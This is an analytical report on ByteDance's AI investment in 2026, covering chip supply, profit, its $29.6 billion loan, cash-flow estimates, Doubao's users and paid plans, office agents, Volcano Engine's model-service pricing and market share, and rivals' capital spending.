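- $0.4 billion for the H200s, if they arrived.
- $1 billion for the Iluvatar chips, if they cost as much as H200s.
- $5 billion for Qualcomm's chips, if ByteDance provides all of Qualcomm's data centre revenue for a financial year that mostly falls in 2027.
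- $2 billion for MediaTek's, if it provides all of that company's AI chip revenue for 2026.

ByteDance would have to spend the other $29 billion or so on chips from Huawei and Cambricon, chips of its own design, and Nvidia chips bought for use abroad. For comparison, Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan, or about $4.5 billion, on Nvidia chips in 2027. ByteDance's smaller budget of 200 billion yuan looks much more manageable, because it would leave about $7 billion to spend on chips from the same sources.

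Tencent's recent spending is the best evidence that such a leap is possible. Its capital expenditure reached 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter, more than six times the figure a year earlier. But that was 27 billion yuan a month, about half the pace ByteDance would have needed from June to reach its ceiling. ByteDance could have come close only by buying very large numbers of Nvidia servers abroad, or perhaps by paying in advance for chips due in 2027, which would add nothing to its computing power in 2026. A total well below $70 billion is therefore more likely.

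The November rule came too late to have much effect on this, with only six weeks of the year left. It matters more for the $100 billion that ByteDance has discussed spending in 2027. Three of Reuters' sources expect AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow, and Alibaba does not expect its own chip production to ramp up until 2027 or 2028. ByteDance will have trouble finding enough chips to spend that much on unless Washington grants licences for the overseas sites or Chinese foundries expand faster than expected.

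## June to September 2026: how ByteDance pays for it

Bloomberg reported in May that profit would pay for much of the $70 billion. A few weeks later, ByteDance asked banks for its largest foreign loan ever. Its earnings and the loan could probably pay for one year of spending at $70 billion, but $100 billion in 2027 would be much harder to afford.

### What ByteDance earned in 2025

The profit claim relies on a 2025 figure of roughly $50 billion that began as a forecast. Bloomberg Law's *TikTok Owner ByteDance on Track for $50 Billion Profit in 2025* (2025) cites people who said in December that ByteDance had made about $40 billion in the first three quarters and had already beaten its internal target for the year.

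Four months later, the Chinese press reported that ByteDance's profit had fallen by more than 70%. Lv (2026) writes in *ByteDance’s Annual Profit Tumbles Over 70% on TikTok Owner's AI Investment* that this would take it from $33 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion. Lv's source blamed the drop on heavy spending on computing power, infrastructure and research in the second half of the year.

AI spending cannot explain a gap this large. If ByteDance had made $40 billion by September and $9 billion for the full year, it would have lost $31 billion in the last quarter. Its reported capital spending for all of 2025 was $21 to $25 billion, and only a fraction of that is deducted from profit in the year it is spent.

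The accounting items ByteDance cited in response explain the fall better. Li Liang, a vice-president at Douyin, said changes in preferred stock and option costs were the main cause, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 21)* (2026). The Standard reports that the 70% figure includes these items because it follows International Financial Reporting Standards.

A company may have to record a paper loss when its investors' preferred shares rise in value. If those shares made up a fifth of the company, a $200 billion rise in its valuation could produce a $40 billion loss. The one-fifth figure is hypothetical, but a loss of about that size would reduce a $50 billion profit to $9 billion.

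A company records the value of the options it gives its staff as an expense, but it pays no cash unless it later buys the shares back. ByteDance has begun buying back "Doubao shares", a virtual stock tied to its AI model business, at $13.08 each, according to CnTechPost's *ByteDance 2025 profit plunges over 70% as AI spending surges* (2026). Some of these staff costs therefore eventually use cash that could have bought servers.

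Li has an interest in playing down bad news, but his account would explain both leaks. He also conceded that the operating margin (profit from running the business as a share of revenue) slipped in the second half of 2025. He blamed slower growth in Douyin's online shopping and more investment in new businesses.

### Less profit on more revenue

In the first half of 2026, ByteDance's revenue rose by around 30% to $120 billion while its profit slipped to $20 billion. That is a net margin of about 16.7%, down from 26% in 2023 and 21% in 2024, according to 凤凰网's account of reports in The Information.

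Those three margins leave out 2025, so they don't show whether the decline was steady. The table adds 2025, using Sacra's revenue estimates. The figures for 2023 and the first half of 2025 are calculated from the reported growth rates and margins.

| Period | Revenue | Net profit | Net margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about $120 billion | about $31 billion | 26% |
| 2024 | $155 billion | $33 billion | 21% |
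| First half of 2025 | about $92 billion | $20–22 billion | 22–24% |
| 2025, from Bloomberg's sources | about $186 billion | about $50 billion | 27% |
| 2025, from the Chinese press | about $186 billion | about $9 billion | 5% |
| First half of 2026 | $120 billion | $20 billion | 16.7% |

Neither figure for 2025 fits the trend, so it is more useful to compare the first half of 2026 with the first half of 2025. ByteDance's revenue rose by about $28 billion but its profit fell slightly, so its costs, including tax, rose by around 40%. Its revenue for the six months matched that for all of 2023, but its profit was about a third lower.

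The Information links the fall in profit to higher AI investment. Depreciation probably accounts for no more than about $4 billion of the roughly $29 billion in extra costs, even if ByteDance was already spending at a rate of $70 billion a year. The rest must be running costs, which could include rent for foreign data centres, electricity, AI researchers' pay and the expense of selling more goods on TikTok. ByteDance had warned shareholders that technology investment and the cost of complying with foreign rules would rise further in 2026, Jiemian reports.

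The half-year figures also cast doubt on the $50 billion. If ByteDance made $20 to $22 billion in the first half of 2025, it would have needed $18 to $20 billion in the third quarter alone, almost as much as in the previous six months, to reach $40 billion by September. The two sets of sources may define profit differently, or the third quarter may have included a one-off gain, such as a rise in the value of ByteDance's investments. Doubling the profit for the first half of 2026 gives $40 billion a year, a safer estimate of how much ByteDance has available to spend.

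### The $29.6 billion loan

ByteDance asked banks in June for a three-year, $20 billion loan with an option to extend it to five years, according to Deccan Chronicle's *ByteDance Seeks $20 Billion In Its Largest-Ever Offshore Loan* (2026). Citigroup and JPMorgan coordinated the loan, which was to be syndicated, meaning that many banks would each lend part of the money on the same terms. Banks that promised at least $1 billion got the most senior title in the syndicate, and those that promised at least $500 million got the next most senior, 鞭牛士 reports.

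By the 19 August deadline, banks had offered more than $30 billion, and ByteDance used an option to enlarge the loan. In early September it settled on $29.6 billion. This was Asia's second-largest dollar loan of the year, after a $40 billion bridge loan to the Japanese investor SoftBank, according to *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？* (丁, 2026). Banks may have been especially eager because Asia's loan market had just had its weakest first half in 16 years. ByteDance took nearly everything they offered, so it is unclear how much more it could have borrowed at the same price.

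The loan is also cheaper than the last one. ByteDance will at first pay 0.68 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark for the cost of borrowing dollars overnight, compared with 0.85 points before, according to Dina (2026), in *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia’s second-biggest loan this year*. The lower margin saves only about $50 million a year, but it suggests lenders see little risk of ByteDance failing to repay. If SOFR averaged 4%, the total interest would be about $1.4 billion a year, which is small compared with $40 billion of profit. But the rate floats, so ByteDance would pay more if US interest rates rose, and the margin will change if ByteDance extends the loan.

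ByteDance and the banks had not signed the loan by 4 September, when the banks were still confirming their shares, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly lines up a $29.6 billion syndicated loan* (2026). On 15 September, 凤凰网 reported that ByteDance had recently obtained about $30 billion from banks, but did not mention a signature. No known report up to early December confirms that the loan was signed or describes further borrowing by ByteDance.

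ByteDance says the new loan is for "general corporate purposes", which could cover almost anything. Dina takes this to mean data centres, which is plausible given the timing. But ByteDance could also use some of the money to repay old debt. It borrowed $10.8 billion in 2024 and used part of that to refinance a $5 billion loan from 2021. If it repaid the whole 2024 loan from the new loan, $18.8 billion would be left.

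ByteDance, though profitable, may also borrow because most of its revenue is in yuan and China restricts how much money companies can move out of the country. Dollars borrowed abroad are easier to spend on a data centre in Thailand or on Nvidia servers outside China.

### Selling a games studio

In March 2026, Savvy Games Group of Saudi Arabia agreed to buy all of Moonton, ByteDance's Shanghai games studio, for more than $6 billion. CnTechPost describes the sale as a way to recover money from businesses outside ByteDance's main plans while chip prices rise.

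The $6 billion from selling Moonton would help, but it would cover only about one month of a $70 billion annual budget. The money comes only once, and ByteDance gives up whatever the studio would have earned.

ByteDance separated Dongchedi, a car information business, from the group in 2023. Dongchedi raised about $600 million in 2024, but that money came from investors in Dongchedi itself, so it does not appear to have gone towards ByteDance's servers.

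### A $70 billion year in cash

To find the cash that ByteDance's business produced, one has to add depreciation back to its $40 billion of profit, because depreciation reduces profit but uses no cash. Subtracting $70 billion of capex from profit alone gives a shortfall of $30 billion, but this counts some equipment twice, once as capex and once as depreciation.

ByteDance does not publish its depreciation, but a rough estimate for 2026 is $14 billion, ignoring anything bought before 2024. The company spent about 80 billion yuan ($11 billion) on AI assets in 2024, according to 丁, and around $25 billion in total in 2025. If everything lasts five years, depreciation in 2026 would be about $2 billion on the 2024 purchases and $5 billion on the 2025 purchases. Another $70 billion spent evenly over 2026 would add $7 billion, since the average machine would be in use for only half the year.

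| Cash in 2026, if ByteDance spends $70 billion | Billion dollars |
|---|---|
| Profit (twice the first half) | 40 |
| Depreciation added back | +14 |
| Cash from the business | 54 |
| Capital spending | −70 |
| Gap before borrowing | −16 |
| New loan | +29.6 |
| Left over | 13.6 |

On these assumptions, the business would pay for 77% of the spending, which supports Bloomberg's claim that profit would cover much of it. The loan would more than cover the rest. Even if ByteDance also repaid the 2024 loan, it would have $2.8 billion left, plus $6 billion if the Moonton sale went through and Savvy paid in full.

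The real result could differ by many billions. Profit may include gains or losses that involve no cash, and ByteDance may pay for chips months before or after they arrive. It may also buy back shares, which uses cash but does not reduce profit. Its cash reserves would help, but their size is not public. Still, profit would have to fall $13 billion short of the estimate before this year's spending used up the loan.

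ByteDance would not need the loan for the smaller budget of just over 200 billion yuan, or about $29 billion, because the business would produce over $20 billion more than that. If chip shortages kept spending well below the ceiling, most of the loan would be available for 2027.

### The charge for later years

The next table shows how depreciation would build up if ByteDance spent $70 billion in 2026 and the full $100 billion it has discussed for 2027. As before, it assumes a five-year life and half a year's depreciation in the year of purchase.

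| Purchases | Depreciation in 2026 | In 2027 | In 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024: $11 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| 2025: $25 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| 2026: $70 billion | $7 billion | $14 billion | $14 billion |
| 2027: $100 billion | | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| Total | $14 billion | $31 billion | $41 billion |

In 2028 depreciation would slightly exceed a year's profit at the current rate, even without counting chips bought that year. The actual charge would be lower if much of the money went on buildings, which last longer, and higher if AI chips became obsolete sooner. Over a four-year life, depreciation on the 2026 purchases alone would be $17.5 billion in each full year instead of $14 billion.

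This is also why profit for the first half of 2026 looks better than it would with the full charge. Most of the cost of that year's equipment would be charged after December.

### Why ByteDance can afford it better than its rivals

ByteDance earned an average of $10 billion a quarter in the first half of 2026. Alibaba made 19.9 billion yuan, or about $3 billion, in the third quarter, excluding investment gains and similar items, according to 证券日报's *从最新季报看互联网大厂AI转型现状* (2026). The periods and definitions differ, but ByteDance is clearly more profitable. Alibaba also sold about $10 billion of new shares in August to pay for AI, while ByteDance used loans. ByteDance's advantage over Tencent is smaller because Tencent also makes large profits, though they fell 6% in the third quarter on Tencent's preferred measure.

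ByteDance's debt is modest for its size. The 2024 loan and the new one total $40.4 billion, about nine months of the cash the business would produce in the example. The company may have other debts that haven't leaked, but banks that examined it were willing to lend almost $30 billion at one of the lowest rates for a Chinese technology company.

ByteDance can also accept lower profits more easily because it has no public share price to protect. At an internal meeting in August, co-founder Zhang Yiming said ByteDance should be willing to give up some short-term gains for long-term goals.

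### Why $100 billion in 2027 would be a strain

If the business again produced $54 billion before depreciation in 2027, a $100 billion budget would leave a gap of $46 billion, nearly three times the gap in the 2026 example. The money left over from the loan and the sale of Moonton would cover about $20 billion of that, and ByteDance would have to draw the other $26 billion from its reserves or borrow it. Reported profit would fall from $40 billion to $23 billion, or to slightly above $23 billion after the tax saving.

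If the business produced 20% more cash before depreciation, the gap would shrink to about $35 billion and profit would be about $34 billion. But in the first half of 2026, revenue grew 30% and profit did not rise. To keep profit at $40 billion in 2028, ByteDance would need to earn $81 billion before depreciation, 50% more than in 2026. Advertising and shopping could supply some of the increase, but Doubao and the cloud business would probably have to start earning substantial amounts too.

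Borrowing another $26 billion would bring ByteDance's known debt to about $66 billion, or roughly 15 months of the cash its business generates at the 2026 rate. That would not make it insolvent, but banks might charge more for a third large loan if profit were falling. The first $29.6 billion would also fall due in 2029, or 2031 with the extension, while depreciation was still high.

ByteDance's managers can avoid most of this by spending less. They have discussed spending $100 billion only if the economy and the business environment stay favourable, and they could cut server orders if either got worse. Rent on data centres already leased and depreciation on chips already bought would be harder to cut.

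## June to December 2026: holding the lead in China and earning from it

In the first half of 2026, more than 200 million people used Doubao each day, but the app took in less than 1 million yuan ($150,000) a day, mostly from shopping commissions, according to a LatePost report cited in 凤凰网科技's *豆包大模型的日均tokens调用量达到180万亿* (2026). From June, ByteDance began charging for part of Doubao, launched an office product and pushed harder to sell its models to businesses. Its lead in users grew, but Alibaba and Tencent are ahead in several of the markets where customers pay.

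### The paid plans and the 6.1 million who left

In early May ByteDance added prices to Doubao's page in Apple's App Store. The cheapest plan costs 68 yuan ($10) a month or 688 yuan a year, and the most expensive costs 500 yuan a month or 5,088 yuan a year, according to 中财网's *第三方数据显示豆包推出付费计划后月活减少610万* (2026).

ByteDance explained only a month later what the money would buy. On 3 June it announced a professional version for work such as programming, data analysis, design and financial research, Yicai reported. Search, writing, image generation, and voice and video chats would stay free, and the professional tools would be free up to a limit.

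Some users apparently left before they could pay for anything. The tracker Aicpb counted 330 million monthly Doubao users in May, down 6.1 million, or 1.8%, from April. Its founder, Li Bangzhu, called this worrying and thought ByteDance might have started charging too early. He spoke to the South China Morning Post, whose owner, Alibaba, also runs the rival Qwen. That is a reason to be careful with the paper's emphasis, though the count comes from Aicpb.

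王 (2026), in *别拿3.45亿当底气*, blames how people first came to Doubao. They tapped on it while watching Douyin, found it preinstalled on a new phone, or had a younger relative set it up, and nobody had suggested to them that it was worth money. Qwen gained over 13 million users in the same month, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent all indicated that their chatbots would stay free.

The timing fits this explanation, but one month's fall of under 2% could have other causes, and it did not last. ByteDance started charging on 24 June, and by September Doubao had tens of millions more users than in the spring, according to QuestMobile, another tracker. The paid plans did not drive people away in large numbers, but the number of subscribers is not public.

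### Doubao's audience after March

The count of 345 million monthly users is out of date. QuestMobile's figure for September is 419 million, 21% higher (杨, *QuestMobile发布Q3中国AI应用市场发展报告*, 2026). The table's middle column comes from QuestMobile's half-year ranking (凤凰网科技, *QuestMobile发布AI原生APP用户规模榜*, 2026).

| Millions of monthly users | March 2026 | First half of 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
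| Doubao (ByteDance) | 345 | 382 | 419 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 166 | 167 | 158 |
| DeepSeek | 127 | 130 | 123 |
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | below 127 | below 130 | no figure |

Doubao gained 74 million users in six months, while Qwen and DeepSeek both lost a few million. About three quarters of the 546 million people in China who use AI-native apps now use Doubao.

Estimates of Doubao's lead vary by data firm. Aicpb counted 234 million Qwen users in May, far more than QuestMobile did, and put Doubao less than 100 million ahead. Xsignal, which also counts people who use the chatbots' websites, reported 528 million users for Doubao in June, over 200 million for Qwen and under 100 million for Yuanbao (杜 and 罗, 2026, *AI App半年考*). All three firms put Doubao first by a wide margin.

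Doubao passed 200 million daily users by September, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly cuts Doubao’s general-session team after app passes 200 million DAU* (2026). It had probably done so by June, since LatePost used that figure for the first half of the year. QuestMobile counted 181 million daily users for Doubao on 30 September and 29 million for Qwen. By those counts, about 43% of Doubao's monthly users open it on a given day, compared with 18% of Qwen's.

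But total use has almost stopped growing. The average Doubao user spent 132.5 minutes in the app in September, 7.8% less than in June, according to 金融界's *豆包、DeepSeek分居月人均使用频次和时长首位，QuestMobile报告称AI入口大战接近尾声* (2026). If the half-year count of 382 million describes June, the number of users rose by 10% between the two months but their total time in the app rose by only about 1%. New users who open the app only occasionally would lower the average even if existing users spent as much time as before.

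By contrast, the average time for DeepSeek's users rose 9.5% to 136.7 minutes, slightly above Doubao's average. Doubao still has over three times DeepSeek's total use because it has many more users. Yuanbao's average was 78.6 minutes.

These rankings leave out AI features inside other apps. QuestMobile counted 639 million monthly users of such features, including those in WeChat and the payment app Alipay, so Yuanbao's numbers understate Tencent's strength as a competitor.

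### Earning from a free app

Xsignal estimates that running Doubao's models costs about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) a year, on top of tens of billions for chips. Less than 1 million yuan a day is under 365 million yuan a year, or less than 5% of the running cost alone. This comparison somewhat overstates the app's shortfall, because part of that cost appears to come from other ByteDance products and outside customers.

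At 688 yuan a year, 11.6 million subscribers would bring in 8 billion yuan. That is under 3% of Doubao's monthly users, which sounds achievable. But ByteDance would need another 14.5 million subscribers to cover each additional 10 billion yuan spent on chips, and people who pay for professional tools will use more computing than someone who asks for a recipe.

王 doubts that Doubao's users will pay. Only 45% of them live in China's largest and richest cities, and many older people first tried AI by phoning the chatbot. Paying users mostly get a larger allowance and priority at busy times, which is of little use to someone who asks one question and closes the app.

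ByteDance can also earn money from these users without asking them to pay for AI. Since 10 August it has charged hotels about 12% (11.4% for software and 0.6% for payment) on rooms that people book through Doubao, according to TechNode's *Doubao Introduces a 12% Service Fee for Hotel Bookings* (2026). On a 500-yuan room the fee is 60 yuan, almost as much as a month's subscription. About 17,000 such bookings a day would bring in 1 million yuan a day, as much as the whole app could have been earning in the first half of the year.

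Earning commissions through a chatbot resembles how ByteDance makes money on Douyin, where merchants pay instead of viewers. Unlike a subscription, though, a commission may lead the chatbot to recommend whatever pays best, and users may then trust it less.

In September, ByteDance was halving a team of about 50 people who planned and evaluated Doubao's chat, and moving some of them to work on making money, according to LatePost.

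On 24 November ByteDance also opened a test of Xiaodou, a separate assistant that can proactively complete tasks for its user. Testers need an invitation and get a free allowance, according to TechNode's *ByteDance opens invitation-only beta for Xiaodou personal AI assistant* (2026). ByteDance plans to move Xiaodou's abilities into Doubao gradually but has given no dates. An assistant that books and buys things would create more chances to charge commission, but it would use many more tokens than a chat.

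### Doubao Work and WorkBuddy

ByteDance launched Doubao Work, an agent that connects to the company's office software, Lark, on 25 August. It splits a job into steps and carries them out, and can operate a user's computer with permission. A manager might ask it to gather last week's sales, put them in a spreadsheet and draft a message to the team. Chinese technology companies turned to office AI because their costly holiday campaigns for chatbots had brought only brief surges of users, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance Launches Doubao Work as China’s Tech Giants Pivot to Office AI*.

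Tencent was already ahead in September, when its agent, WorkBuddy, had 32 million monthly users, compared with 9.8 million for Baidu's office agent and 7.9 million for Alibaba's, according to QuestMobile. Tencent and ByteDance published newer figures on 18 November, which the table gives as reported in Yicai Global's *Tencent, ByteDance Tout AI Office App Gains as User Numbers Surge*.

| | WorkBuddy (Tencent) | Doubao Work (ByteDance) |
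|---|---|---|
| Daily users, November 2026 | over 10 million | over 8 million |
| Yearly revenue at the current rate | over $500 million | over $300 million, from businesses only |
| Tokens per day | over 100 trillion | unpublished |

Doubao Work came close to WorkBuddy in under three months, which is impressive even though both companies are reporting on their own products.

The outlets disagree about whether Doubao Work or WorkBuddy makes money more effectively. 财新网's *腾讯WorkBuddy和豆包办公日活破千万和800万 办公智能体竞争加剧* (2026) favors Doubao Work, but WorkBuddy's published revenue is higher both in total and per daily user, at about $50 against $38. Tencent annualized its latest seven days of sales, so one good week could inflate its total. ByteDance counted only recurring revenue from businesses, so its total leaves out individual subscribers. They would have to pay about $200 million a year for Doubao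 Work to match WorkBuddy's total. That is possible, but there is no evidence of it yet, so WorkBuddy is probably ahead.

WorkBuddy's 100 trillion tokens a day looks large beside ByteDance's total. The latest known figure for all the Doubao models is 180 trillion a day in June, up from 120 trillion in March. That 50% rise was clearly slower than the doubling in the previous three months. If use had kept growing at that rate, it would have reached about 350 trillion a day by November. This one Tencent product may therefore use more than a quarter as many tokens as all the Doubao models combined.

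The comparison is weak evidence of which company's models are in greater demand. Tencent counts all the tokens that pass through its WorkBuddy application, which also runs other companies' models, including DeepSeek's. The average daily user gets through about 10 million tokens, far more than anyone could read, because an agent rereads the same instructions and documents at every step and each reading adds to the count.

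Tencent also earns very little from these tokens. Revenue of $500 million a year works out to about 0.09 yuan per million tokens, compared with the 2.6 yuan ByteDance was charging businesses for its basic model in late 2025. Repeated text costs little to process, but Tencent is probably still giving away much of this computing to win users.

Doubao Work also sells access to other companies' models. It offers Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM (from the Beijing company Zhipu) and shows how quickly each uses up a customer's allowance, according to *豆包工作日活突破800万，企业客户ARR突破20亿元* (吕, 2026). ByteDance can therefore win the office market without the best model if companies prefer its application.

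In early December ByteDance opened a Doubao Work feature to enterprise customers that gives an AI agent a name, a department and a manager in the customer's company. Over 1,000 companies had connected to it, according to TechNode's *ByteDance opens Doubao Work’s AI coworkers to enterprise customers* (2026). New customers get a 14-day free trial, so some of these companies may not be paying. Zhang Fa'en, chief scientist at the enterprise AI company AInnovation, warns that Chinese businesses have never fully got used to paying for software subscriptions.

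### How Volcano Engine sells models by the token

*MaaS，到底给中国云厂商带来了什么？* (产业家, 2026) describes how cloud companies used to rent out processors and storage and charge customers for how much they used. Volcano Engine also sells "model as a service", or MaaS. The customer's software sends text or images to a model on Volcano Engine's servers and gets an answer back, and the customer pays for the tokens sent and received.

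Volcano Engine charges 6 yuan per million tokens read and 30 yuan per million written by Doubao 2.1 Pro, its best language model, according to 证券时报's *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026). Text the system has recently processed and stored costs 1.2 yuan per million tokens. If an agent read a million tokens, nine tenths of them stored, and wrote 20,000, the customer would pay 0.60 yuan for the new text, 1.08 for the stored text and 0.60 for the output, or 2.28 yuan in all. ByteDance estimates a price of 1.96 yuan per million tokens for programming and agents, according to 张's *Token调用量增长超10倍！豆包大模型2.1上线，Seedance 2.5预计7月初正式上线*.

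Chinese suppliers have been fighting a price war over text models, and ByteDance is also competing with American suppliers on price. Volcano Engine's president, Tan Dai, says Doubao 2.1 Pro's overall price is nearly 80% below that of Anthropic's leading model. However, TechNode reported that DeepSeek was planning significant price increases in August.

ByteDance's video model, Seedance 2.0, costs 46 yuan per million tokens, or 28 yuan if the customer supplies footage to edit. A 15-second clip takes about 309,000 tokens, or about 14 yuan, according to 钛媒体's *火山和阿里MaaS“双第一”的虚与实*. The cost of a usable clip can be several times higher because customers may need many attempts to get one.

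That token count, 309,000 per clip, is far below the tens of millions Yang gave when explaining ByteDance's traffic. ByteDance would have to make nearly 600 million clips a day to reach 180 trillion tokens from video alone, so video is unlikely to be the main reason for the growth in tokens. Agents are a better candidate.

Chinese customers spent 10.6 billion yuan on model services in the first half of 2026, almost ten times as much as a year earlier, according to IDC. Their token use grew only about fivefold, so the average price rose from about 2 yuan to 3.7 yuan per million tokens. TMTPost (钛媒体) estimates that video brought in about a third of the revenue from perhaps 3% or 4% of the tokens.

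IDC's figures also show that ByteDance sells only a small share of its tokens this way. IDC counted 2,858 trillion tokens across all suppliers in those six months, or about 16 trillion a day. ByteDance's models were processing 120 trillion a day in March. Even if Volcano Engine had sold every token IDC counted, its sales would have equaled only about 13% of ByteDance's March traffic. Most of the rest presumably came from Doubao and ByteDance's other apps.

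### Who is first in the cloud?

On 29 October Volcano Engine and Alibaba Cloud each announced, citing the same IDC study, that it was China's leading seller of model services. Volcano Engine had 45.1% of the whole market, while Alibaba had 46.6% of the part that covers language models.

The next table gives five measures. IDC did not publish the figures marked "estimate", which 钛媒体 calculated or which follow from its numbers. The language-model shares also appear in 华尔街见闻's *IDC：阿里云占中国大语言模型MaaS市场份额46.6%，位居第一* (2026), and the shares for the whole AI cloud come from 证券时报's *IDC：2025年中国AI云市场规模达到684亿元*.

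| Measure | Size of the market | ByteDance | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens sold on public clouds, 2025 | 1,944 trillion | 49.5% | 28% |
| Revenue from all model services, first half of 2026 | 10.6 billion yuan | 45.1% | 25% (estimate) |
| Revenue from language models only, same period | 5.0 billion yuan | 10.2% | 46.6% |
| Revenue from video and other models, same period | 5.6 billion yuan | 76% (estimate) | 6% (estimate) |
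| Revenue from AI cloud services of all kinds, 2025 | 68.4 billion yuan | 14.7% | 29.7% |

Volcano Engine and Alibaba barely compete for the same revenue. 钛媒体 estimates that 89% of Volcano Engine's model revenue came from video and other non-language models, while 87% of Alibaba's came from language models. Zhipu sold slightly more language-model services than Volcano Engine, with a 10.6% share.

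The overall AI cloud market is the broadest of these markets, and Alibaba's lead matters most there. Most of the 68.4 billion yuan must have come from renting out computing, since model services brought in only about 1 billion yuan in the first half of 2025. ByteDance's share was worth about 10 billion yuan and Alibaba's about 20 billion. Baidu and Huawei had about 8% each.

Alibaba is further ahead if all cloud services count, including ordinary storage and databases. Its AI cloud and computing division took in 48.4 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026, including 12.4 billion from AI products. Volcano Engine does not publish a comparable total, but it earned about 4.8 billion yuan from model services in the first half of the year.

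The car industry shows the same split on a small scale. According to IDC, Alibaba had 45.1% of the 8.3 billion yuan market for car makers' cloud infrastructure in the first half of 2026, while Volcano Engine had 45% of the 0.7 billion yuan market for in-car AI assistants. Volcano Engine is also catching up in cloud infrastructure, where it rose from outside the top five in early 2024 to second place two years later.

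ByteDance's strength in video is profitable for now. Volcano Engine's gross margin on model services was reportedly above 55%, so it was not simply cutting prices to gain market share. In April it raised its 2026 target for model revenue from 10 billion to 15 billion yuan, and by late October it had reportedly raised the target again. Even the April target required twice as much model revenue in the second half of the year as in the first.

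Competitors may make this harder. Kuaishou, which runs a rival short-video app, earned over 1.5 billion yuan from its video model Kling in the first half of the year and has nearly 50,000 business customers. The 1.5 billion yuan includes sales to consumers, but it is about a third of what Volcano Engine earned outside language models. Limited computing power is another obstacle. Soon after Seedance 2.0 came out, one games company complained of waiting more than three hours for a clip despite paying 499 yuan a month.

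Volcano Engine has more room to grow in language models, where it has only a tenth of the market. Alibaba is also growing fast there, and aims to bring its model services and AI software subscriptions to 30 billion yuan a year by December, up from over 16 billion in August.

Volcano Engine's model sales remain small next to ByteDance's spending. If they reach 15 billion yuan in 2026, they will equal 7.5% of a capital budget of 200 billion yuan. Cloud sales do not have to cover all of that budget, because ByteDance also uses the same computing to run Doubao and improve Douyin.

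### How good are the models?

ByteDance released Doubao 2.1 Pro on 23 June and presented it as one of the world's best models. In ByteDance's own published results, the model roughly equalled Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at completing engineering tasks from a command line. It scored 59.8 on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, beating both Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It also had the highest score on GDPval, a set of realistic tasks from 44 occupations.

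ByteDance chose which results to show, so these scores are weaker evidence than an independent test. In a trial with developers, for instance, over 60% preferred Doubao's code to Claude's, but the trial used an older Claude model, Opus 4.6. ByteDance also compared Doubao mainly with American models, and the scores do not rank it against Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM or Tencent's Hy4, the models a Chinese customer would consider instead.

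The indirect evidence suggests that ByteDance has no clear lead in language models. 杜 and 罗 report that Kimi K3, from the startup Moonshot AI, matched Claude Fable 5 on some tests, such as writing code for web pages. Fable 5 is a newer Anthropic model than the ones ByteDance had used for comparison. Doubao Work also offers Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek, so ByteDance evidently thinks customers want those models too. Zhang Yiming reportedly believes ByteDance will trail the American leaders until at least 2029, which is hard to reconcile with the June scores.

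Its 10.2% share of language-model revenue is only weak evidence for the same conclusion. The period IDC measured ended a week after Doubao 2.1 Pro came out, so the figure reflects how customers judged earlier versions.

Good models are also of limited use without enough computing power to run them. After Kimi K3 attracted attention, Moonshot had to restrict some of its consumer services and reserved capacity for paying customers. ByteDance's spending lets it serve far more people, even if a smaller company's model is sometimes better.

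ByteDance's position in video is much stronger. In September, SemiAnalysis rated Seedance the best model of its kind, and customers' spending supports that view. Seedance 2.5, which ByteDance planned to release in early July, makes clips of up to 30 seconds and accepts up to 50 reference images, videos and sounds. ByteDance also upgraded Seedance 2.0 to produce 4K video, which Kling 3.0 also offers. Seedance 3.0 is due in late December, according to TechNode.

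### Does ByteDance lead?

| Measure | Leader in China | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot users | ByteDance, by a wide margin | Strong: three trackers agree |
| Time per chatbot user | DeepSeek, by a few minutes | Moderate: one tracker |
| Office agents | Tencent, narrowly | Moderate: the companies' own figures |
| All model services, by revenue | ByteDance | Strong on the total, less so on the split |
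| Language-model services, by revenue | Alibaba, by a wide margin | Strong, but from before Doubao 2.1 Pro could have much effect |
| AI cloud services of all kinds | Alibaba, with twice ByteDance's revenue | Strong, but from 2025 |
| Video models | Probably ByteDance | Moderate: one expert rating, supported by sales |
| Language models, by quality | No clear leader | Weak: mostly companies' own tests |

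ByteDance leads in consumer AI and in selling video generation, but not in the AI business overall, because Alibaba earns more from the cloud and the market for renting out computing is still much larger than the market for tokens. ByteDance could take the overall lead within a year or two if model services keep growing almost tenfold a year, but only if it sells many more language-model tokens or video stays expensive.

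## Spending by Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, from May to November 2026

Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, ByteDance's main Chinese rivals, are listed companies, so they have to publish financial results, which ByteDance keeps private. In May, ByteDance's reported spending plan for 2026 was much larger than what any of the three was spending. By November, Tencent had spent more in one quarter than in the whole of 2025. It could outspend ByteDance for the year if ByteDance kept to the smaller of its two leaked budgets.

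### The comparison in May

Tencent spent 79.2 billion yuan on capital assets in 2025, and Alibaba spent 126 billion in its financial year to March 2026, according to Simonetta. Baidu spent 12.1 billion yuan in 2025, up from 8.1 billion in 2024, according to its accounts. Together, the three spent about 217 billion yuan. ByteDance was discussing spending 400 to 500 billion yuan in 2026, so even the low end of its range was nearly twice their total.

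But that comparison set ByteDance's planned spending for one year against money its rivals had spent mostly in the year before. According to leaks, ByteDance spent about 150 billion yuan in 2025, 19% more than Alibaba and nearly double what Tencent spent. ByteDance was probably already China's biggest spender, though by a much smaller margin than the May figures suggested.

### Tencent: computing for its own products

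Tencent's capital spending rose from 31.9 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026 to 52.8 billion in the second and 81.4 billion in the third, according to its results. The nine-month total was 166.2 billion, more than twice what it spent in all of 2025.

Tencent's third-quarter spending was 527% higher than a year earlier, but it had spent unusually little in that earlier quarter, 13 billion yuan. The new figure was still three and a half times its average for the first half of 2025, which was about 23 billion yuan a quarter.

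Tencent uses most of its computing power itself, to train the Hy models, run the office agent WorkBuddy and add AI to games, advertising and WeChat. It also rents out processors and sells access to models. Its cloud revenue grew 35% in the third quarter, partly because it gave outside customers more of its computing power.

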